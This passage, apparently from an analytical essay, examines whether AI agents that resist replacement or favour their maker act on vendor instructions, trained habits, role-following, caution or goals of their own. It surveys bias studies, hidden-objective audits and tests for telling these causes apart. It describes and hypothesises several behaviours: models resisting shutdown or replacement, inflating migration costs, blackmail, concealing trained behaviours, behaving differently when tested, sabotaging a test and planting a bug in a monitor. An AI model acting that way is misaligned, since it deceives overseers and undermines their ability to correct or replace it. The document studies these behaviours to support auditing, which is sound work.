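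A preference that follows the model's stated identity isn't loyalty to the company that trained it. When told it was Gemini, GPT-4o favoured a competitor over its real maker. The simplest explanation is that the model has learned to favour whichever identity the prompt gives it. If so, the customer or vendor could redirect the preference by changing one line of the prompt. If W resold V's model as "W's assistant", the insurer's new agent might begin to recommend W's services.

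This also counts against the idea that a model is trying to keep itself in use, because promoting a competitor would make that less likely. But it doesn't rule the idea out, since a model that aimed to protect itself and accepted the false label would also promote the competitor. Lehr and colleagues suggest that associating "self" with "good" could give more capable models a bias towards their own continued operation. They call this an open question and stress that their results do not imply sentience or human-like selfhood.

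### Where the preference is weak or absent

If models had a general attachment to themselves, they should favour both their maker's products and their own writing. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, looked for the second preference. They had models write drafts under simple rules, such as using no commas, and kept 85 drafts that broke a rule. A computer program confirmed that a small edit would fix each one. The model that wrote the draft and a model from another developer then each decided whether to accept the edit.

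Models reviewing corrections to their own work rejected 15.3% of the valid ones, compared with 20.4% for other models. If models favoured their own work, they would have rejected more, although the difference could be chance. When they rejected a correction to their own work, they nearly always said that it was inadequate or broke something else. They simply preferred their original in only one of 39 cases. Guey and Bougault used mid-tier models and caution that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. Their result applies to simple rules, not to questions of style or judgement.

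The evidence on grading is less reassuring. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models check answers against yes-or-no criteria, and compared how often each model wrongly passed its own failed answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. Only two of the 12 showed a clear bias on rules like the ones Guey and Bougault used, but most did on programming problems. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 20 times as often as an unrelated model's.

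The multiple of 20 exaggerates the practical effect, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly and made few errors of any type. It may also reflect repeated misunderstanding rather than favouritism, since a model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code could easily do so again when checking it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) likewise found that a corrected measure cut apparent self-preference on a set of maths problems by more than half for all five models tested, and that what remained was not statistically significant for two of them.

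### What could cause the bias

A model may favour its maker's products because its training data contains more about them. A developer has plenty of its own documentation and might train on more of it than its competitors do. The comparison with control models in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* reduces but doesn't eliminate the effect of a service's general popularity, and it can't isolate the effect of this extra text. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that well-known brands completely dominated models' recommendations when products looked identical, but lost this advantage once there was any visible difference in quality. Familiarity could therefore decide which of two similar cloud services a model recommends.

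Other evidence weakens the familiarity explanation. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found very little general bias towards popular brands, and the six models it tested often left out large, established ones. Familiarity also can't explain why GPT-4o switched its preference when its prompt changed, since its training data stayed the same.

The developer might have trained the preference deliberately, but there is no direct evidence of this. A company-wide policy also would not easily explain why, on short pieces of code, one Gemini model favoured Google and the other did the opposite. Training could also produce a bias unintentionally, because a developer that teaches a model to write working code has to run that code somewhere, and its own services are the easiest to use.

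System instructions are the best-supported cause of the bias in Claude Code, because removing them and the surrounding program changed most of its choices. *The Quiet Bundling* describes the relevant skill as a rule about when to load information, not an order to prefer Anthropic, and considers it natural for a developer's agent to lean towards its own tools. But such instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Catal and colleagues still found a bias when they accessed most models through the makers' APIs and ran the agent projects in a program not tied to any of the vendors.

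Role-following explains the identity experiments well. A model told in its prompt that it is ChatGPT may answer as people would expect an OpenAI representative to. Role-following explains less of Pinkowish's result for the OpenAI models that had no stated identity, unless those models had learned in training who made them.

Of the possible explanations, a goal of the system's own has the least support. Choosing Google's database does nothing obvious to keep a Gemini model in use, and Catal and colleagues say their results are not evidence of intent. Claude's choice of itself as a judge is more suggestive, because it would give the model more work and more influence. But the rate at which Claude chose itself fell from 92% to 7% with the same model parameters, so such a goal would have to depend on what Claude Code told the model. Some models also prefer successors from their own developer,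 but this looks more like brand preference than an attempt by one model to survive. A general preference for AI can't explain a choice between Anthropic and OpenAI, since both sell AI.

These causes can work together. Extra training text could create a slight preference, and a system prompt that names the maker could strengthen it.

### When a company trains a model to protect its market position

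None of these studies found a company that had trained a model to defend its market share, but a company could. Suppose V rewards its agent each time a customer adopts another V service. V's staff have chosen the goal, and the agent works out how to reach it with each customer. It might build the insurer's claims program on V's database and persuade a hospital to try V's speech recognition, without anyone at V having planned either step.

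This is a vendor's strategy, but an adaptive agent carries it out. Like V's retention agent, this agent fails the third condition for self-entrenchment, that the goal be its own. A simple division between lock-in by vendors and entrenchment by AI systems has no place for it, because that division treats the source of the goal and the source of the obstacle as the same thing:

| | V chooses the obstacle | The AI system chooses the obstacle |
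|---|---|---|
| **V wants to keep the customer** | An exit fee | The hybrid: an agent that V has trained to protect its market share |
| **V has no such aim** | A file format that V chose for speed and that happens to make leaving harder | Self-entrenchment if the obstacle serves a goal of the system's own, otherwise a habit |

The hybrid could be harder to deal with than an exit fee, because V could truthfully say it never chose the tactics. A regulator could still order V to change the reward, whereas with self-entrenchment no company would have set the goal.

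The agent might also serve V's goal badly. V stops adding obstacles when they cost more than they bring in, but V's costs don't affect the agent's reward for adoption. If V spent £40,000 a year running a database for which the insurer paid £30,000, the agent would earn its reward even though V lost £10,000. V would presumably fix this once it noticed, but it might not notice while adoption was rising.

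A trained preference for V by name could also outlast the insurer's contract with V. If the insurer moved to W, and W sold the same model, the new agent might keep choosing V's services, and V would gain from a customer that had left. A preference that followed the model's stated identity would switch to W instead.

The case becomes harder to classify if V later tries to stop the behaviour. Suppose a regulator orders V to stop, and V removes the reward and retrains the model, but the agent keeps steering customers towards V. The third condition doesn't settle whether a goal that V assigned and then withdrew is the system's own. If the agent only had a habit of writing code for V's database, more training on other databases might be enough to correct it. If it looked for new ways to tie customers to V after the old ones stopped working, it would be pursuing a goal that nobody with authority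 over it still wanted, and it would make sense to treat that goal as its own.

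## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

Economists face a similar problem with shopping records. Someone who bought a brand of margarine last week is more likely than other shoppers to buy it this week. The records can look the same whether the earlier purchase made changing brands harder or less attractive, or the shopper liked that brand all along.

### Repeat purchases

In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) called the two possibilities true and spurious state dependence. True state dependence arises when an event changes a person's later preferences, prices or constraints, for example by creating a switching cost, so that an otherwise identical person who had not experienced the event would behave differently. Spurious state dependence arises when past behaviour only reflects lasting differences between people that the data don't record, such as stable tastes.

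Suppose half of all shoppers buy brand A 90% of the time, and the other half buy it 10% of the time, whatever they bought before. Among those who bought A last week, the share who buy it again is

(0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.5 = 82%.

Suppose instead that all shoppers are alike and each has an 82% chance of repeating last week's choice. Two weeks of records would look identical in both cases.

A coupon could tell the two explanations apart because it provides outside variation, changing what people buy without changing what they like. If a shop gave a random group of shoppers a coupon so generous that they all bought A, 50% of them would buy A the following week if only tastes mattered, compared with 82% if the previous purchase mattered.

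Following the same people for longer also helps, because researchers can compare each person with their own past. Heckman used such data on married women and found that, for those past their childbearing years, earlier work made current work more likely, even after he allowed for lasting differences between the women. Estimates that handled those differences badly greatly overstated the effect.

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, reached a similar conclusion about shopping. Using purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice, they found that neither differences in taste nor temporary changes in taste that carried over between purchases fully explained repeat buying. The effect of past purchases fitted loyalty, in which buying a brand makes people prefer it, but did not fit explanations based on the effort of searching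 for alternatives or on learning about them. Each mechanism gives companies different incentives when they set prices.

Records that start midway cause a further difficulty, because a shopper's first recorded purchase already reflects earlier, unrecorded ones. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction and found that simple ways of handling the problem can distort the estimated effect by a factor of up to 2 to 2.5. The insurer would have a similar problem if it began keeping its agent's logs only in the third year, when the staff and software had already adapted to the agent.

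### Six interventions

Suppose the logs show that the agent has resisted every proposed move to W, by giving discouraging advice or by creating obstacles. At least five explanations would fit:

- Vendor strategy: V has instructed the agent to keep the customer.
- Retention habit: V's training rewarded replies that kept customers.
- Role-following: the agent's instructions call it the insurer's current system, so it argues the way such a system might.
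- Ordinary caution: migration is risky, and the agent points this out.
- Own goal: staying in place serves an outcome that nobody assigned.

The insurer needs a change that, like the coupon, affects only one possible cause. The table shows what should happen to the agent's resistance if each explanation were the only correct one.

| Intervention | Vendor strategy | Retention habit | Role-following | Ordinary caution | Own goal | Explanations that agree |
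|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee V's revenue, but replace the agent | Falls | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | All except vendor strategy |
| Keep the agent intact, but pay W instead of V | Stays | Stays | Falls | Falls | Falls | Strategy and habit; role, caution and own goal |
| Offer V's successor, then W's model | Resists W only | Resists W only | Resists both | Resists both | Resists both | Strategy and habit; role, caution and own goal |
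| Remove the retention reward and retrain | Stays | Falls | Stays | Stays | Stays | All except habit |
| Run the same model in-house under neutral instructions | Falls | Stays | Falls | Stays | Stays | Strategy and role; habit, caution and own goal |
| Move to an unrelated model and clear all artefacts | Falls | Falls | Stays | Stays | Falls | Strategy, habit and own goal; role and caution |

The first two interventions separate V's interests from the agent's. The insurer could promise V the same payments for three years whether or not the insurer kept the agent. V would then have little reason to obstruct the move and could withdraw its instruction, but an agent that objected for any other reason would still have that reason. Alternatively, W could take over the contract and host the same model with the same notes, tools and permissions. V would lose its revenue, but the agent would keep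 its role and could pursue any goal of its own as before. A cautious agent would also have less to warn about, because so little of the work would change.

An upgrade from V keeps the insurer as V's customer, so neither an instruction to retain customers nor a habit of doing so would give the agent a reason to resist it. An agent that needs to stay in place to achieve a goal would object to both V's successor and W's model, unless it expected the successor to serve the same goal. An agent following a role might resist both replacements if it was cast as "our current claims system", but might welcome V's if it was cast as "V's assistant". A cautious agent should object more to whichever change involves more work.

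Removing the reward and retraining the model should weaken a retention habit. The prediction for a goal of the model's own is the least certain in the table, because retraining might also weaken a goal that the reward helped create.

The insurer can run the same model itself only if the developer has released the model's weights (its trained parameters). Doing so would remove V's instructions, and the insurer could write neutral ones that gave the agent no position to defend. The wording would need care, because one line about identity redirected some models' preferences in the experiments by Lehr and colleagues. Any remaining resistance would come from the parameters or from sensible caution.

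The comparison with an unrelated model, in the last row, is especially useful because it is the only test for which ordinary caution and a goal of the agent's own lead to different predictions. It also costs little, because the insurer doesn't have to migrate first. The insurer could have a third developer's model estimate the migration cost from the claim records, without the old agent's notes. If that estimate was also £2 million, the old agent's figure was probably reasonable, although both models could share a bias. If it was £1.5 million, the insurer could add the notes and run the estimate again to find out whether they had inflated the old agent's figure.

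### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has seen the agent argue against W several times. The auditor puts the chance that the agent has a goal of its own at 5%, a retention incentive at 60%, and everything else at 35%. V then offers a cheaper successor that needs no new software, and the agent resists that too.

The auditor thinks an agent with its own goal would do this 70% of the time. It might not always do so, because it might expect the successor to serve its goal or see that open resistance would attract attention. An agent with a retention habit would resist 20% of the time, perhaps because any talk of replacement sets off the habit. The auditor also uses 20% for everything else. These figures are all invented. By Bayes' rule,

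P(own goal | resistance) = (0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.60 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.2) = 0.035 / 0.225 ≈ 16%.

The chance of an own goal has tripled, but a retention incentive is still much more likely, at 53%. If the agent had accepted the upgrade, the chance of an own goal would have fallen to about 2%.

The 20% figure for everything else may be too low, because that category includes role-following and caution, either of which could make an agent resist an upgrade. If agents in that category resisted half the time, the chance of an own goal would rise only to about 11%.

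Two more results as strong as the first would raise the probability from 16% to 39% and then to 69%, but only if the tests were independent. Rewording the question about V's successor would mostly repeat the same test. The auditor would learn more from an unrelated model's cost estimate, which could rule out honest caution as an explanation.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Experiments can identify an agent's goal from its behaviour alone only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues its goal perfectly and that researchers can place it in any environment they like. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and an agent with a harmful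 goal may behave well when that helps it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the agent's average score on a task, R₀ is the score from random actions, and R* is the score the agent would get by making full use of its abilities. If random play builds a tower 15 cm high, full use of the agent's abilities would build one of 18 cm, and the agent builds one of 17 cm, its goal-directedness is two-thirds.

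To estimate R*, the researchers tested models on each part of a task separately. One part was estimating a block's height from noisy measurements, which models could repeat as often as they liked. Most of the models did this reasonably well on its own but worse as part of building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

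This measure concerns goals that somebody has given a model, not goals of its own. But the method could help the insurer tell whether its agent had inflated an estimate or lacked skill. The insurer could ask the agent to estimate the cost of past migrations at other companies. If those estimates were usually within 5% of the true cost, but the estimate for its own replacement was 33% too high, lack of skill would be a poor explanation. The insurer should request both kinds of estimate within tasks of similar length, since models may take less care over one step of a larger job.

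Arghal and colleagues also looked inside a model, gpt-oss-20b, which they had move through a grid to a marked square one step at a time. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the agent always collected the key and opened the door. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its moves that were not on a shortest path, 75% were towards the key. In another test, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key 67% of the time.

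In these runs, the agent may have treated the key as useful because the prompt had described what keys and doors do. This explanation is simpler than a goal of collecting keys, which an observer might infer from the same runs. Similarly, the insurer's agent might react to the word "migration" because that word usually signals trouble.

The researchers then trained probes, small networks that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the moves the agent was planning. The agent's actions broadly fitted this map, so some moves that looked like mistakes on the real grid may have made sense on the agent's own map. The researchers could check the probes' answers because they knew where the marked square was. Without a known answer to check against, it would be much harder to build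 such a probe for a goal that nobody assigned.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Some researchers treat finding the cause of suspicious behaviour as a task in its own right. Aditya and Gerson describe a coding agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent could be scheming or confused, and each would need a different fix. *Model Incrimination* makes the same point, that concerning behaviour isn't enough to establish bad intent. It provides six test environments where models show such behaviour, so that investigators can practise generating and checking hypotheses about the cause.

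A model's written reasoning can suggest the wrong cause for its behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes research that found sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it resorted to blackmail. A model may therefore mention its survival even when that isn't why it acted.

The most systematic test of auditing methods is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. The behaviours included subtle self-promotion and secretly encouraging users to become emotionally attached. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right.

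| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Adding a tool that has the model continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Adding a tool that has the model write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Adding a tool that dictates the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |

The tools in the last three rows each used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than conversation. Methods that examined the tested model's internal activity did worse than these three tools overall, though they helped with some models.

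Results also depended on how the researchers implanted and concealed the behaviour. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points.

The investigator reliably found self-promotion and emotional bonding through conversation alone, because the models showed these behaviours in ordinary replies. Behaviours that appeared only in certain circumstances could be much harder to find. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but behaved normally with everyone else, and conversation rarely exposed this. When a tool made these models write the user's side of the conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on some versions. An agent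 that became obstructive only after reading about W would likewise seem normal in most conversations.

Some tools created false leads. One altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the model often confessed to misalignment it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, led investigators to pursue ideas such as self-preservation, which was not among the 14 behaviours. Investigators without the summaries almost never raised it. Similarly, the insurer's auditor could suspect self-entrenchment where there is none after reading a lot about it.

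The success rates may be too optimistic for real systems. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves clear traces in its internal activity. The AuditBench models all had such training, but a goal that emerged gradually during ordinary training might not leave such clear traces. Human auditors have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, and another in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose.

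### What can defeat the tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary work. In one variant of the role-reversal benchmark for self-preservation, models were told they were being evaluated. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* reports that this lowered the self-preservation rate of the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B by 13.5 points but barely changed the rate of the version without extended reasoning. The drop is only suggestive, because the reasoning version's rate varied just as much between runs.

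Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles that called for unconventional solutions, or as simulations without consequences, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. The insurer might then see an agent sabotage a test migration even though it wouldn't sabotage a real one.

A real upgrade gives better evidence than a staged one because an agent with its own goal may recognise the test and resist only as often as any other agent. If the agent in the worked example did this half the time, its chance of resisting would fall from 70% to 45%, and a positive result would raise the probability that it has its own goal to about 11% instead of 16%. If it did this every time, the auditor would learn nothing from the result.

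Several causes can act at once. Suppose the agent has both an instruction from V and a goal of its own, and either is enough to make it exaggerate the cost of moving in 60% of trials. The rate would stay at 60% if the insurer guaranteed V's revenue, because the goal would remain, or if it kept the agent but paid W, because the instruction would remain. An insurer that tried each change separately might wrongly conclude that neither cause mattered. The rate would drop only if the insurer kept both V and the agent, and then asked for a cost estimate for its records.

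The insurer would probably see too few real upgrades to measure a rate. Even with simulated upgrades, it would need about 350 trials per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in resistance from 40% to 30%. Hundreds of runs of one prompt would mostly measure that prompt's effect. Anthropic advises similar caution about the frequencies in its own audits, because its researchers searched for failures and often adapted scenarios to particular models. A model with a low rate might still fail in a scenario that nobody tried.

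Most customers also lack the necessary access. Only the developer can remove a reward and retrain a model, unless the weights are open. The best tools in AuditBench worked without access to a model's internal activity, but they required control over the format of the conversation, which a hosted service may not offer. With conversation alone, the insurer would be closer to the 35.5% success rate, and at least nine of its ten guesses would still be wrong.

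Incident reports are another source of evidence, but they rarely allow controlled comparisons. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected reports of possible scheming by AI systems and assessed them with an AI classifier instructed to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. That instruction avoids many false accusations but could miss an agent whose obstruction looks like bad documentation. The paper also notes that incompetence becomes a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models improve.

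Finally, testing can change the system, because an agent that keeps notes on one staged upgrade may recognise the next. The insurer should therefore keep its test plans where the agent can't access them and restore the agent's notes to their earlier state after each trial.

Retraining a model after it fails could also hide the behaviour instead of removing it. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, the models admitted their hidden behaviours much less often but still showed them.
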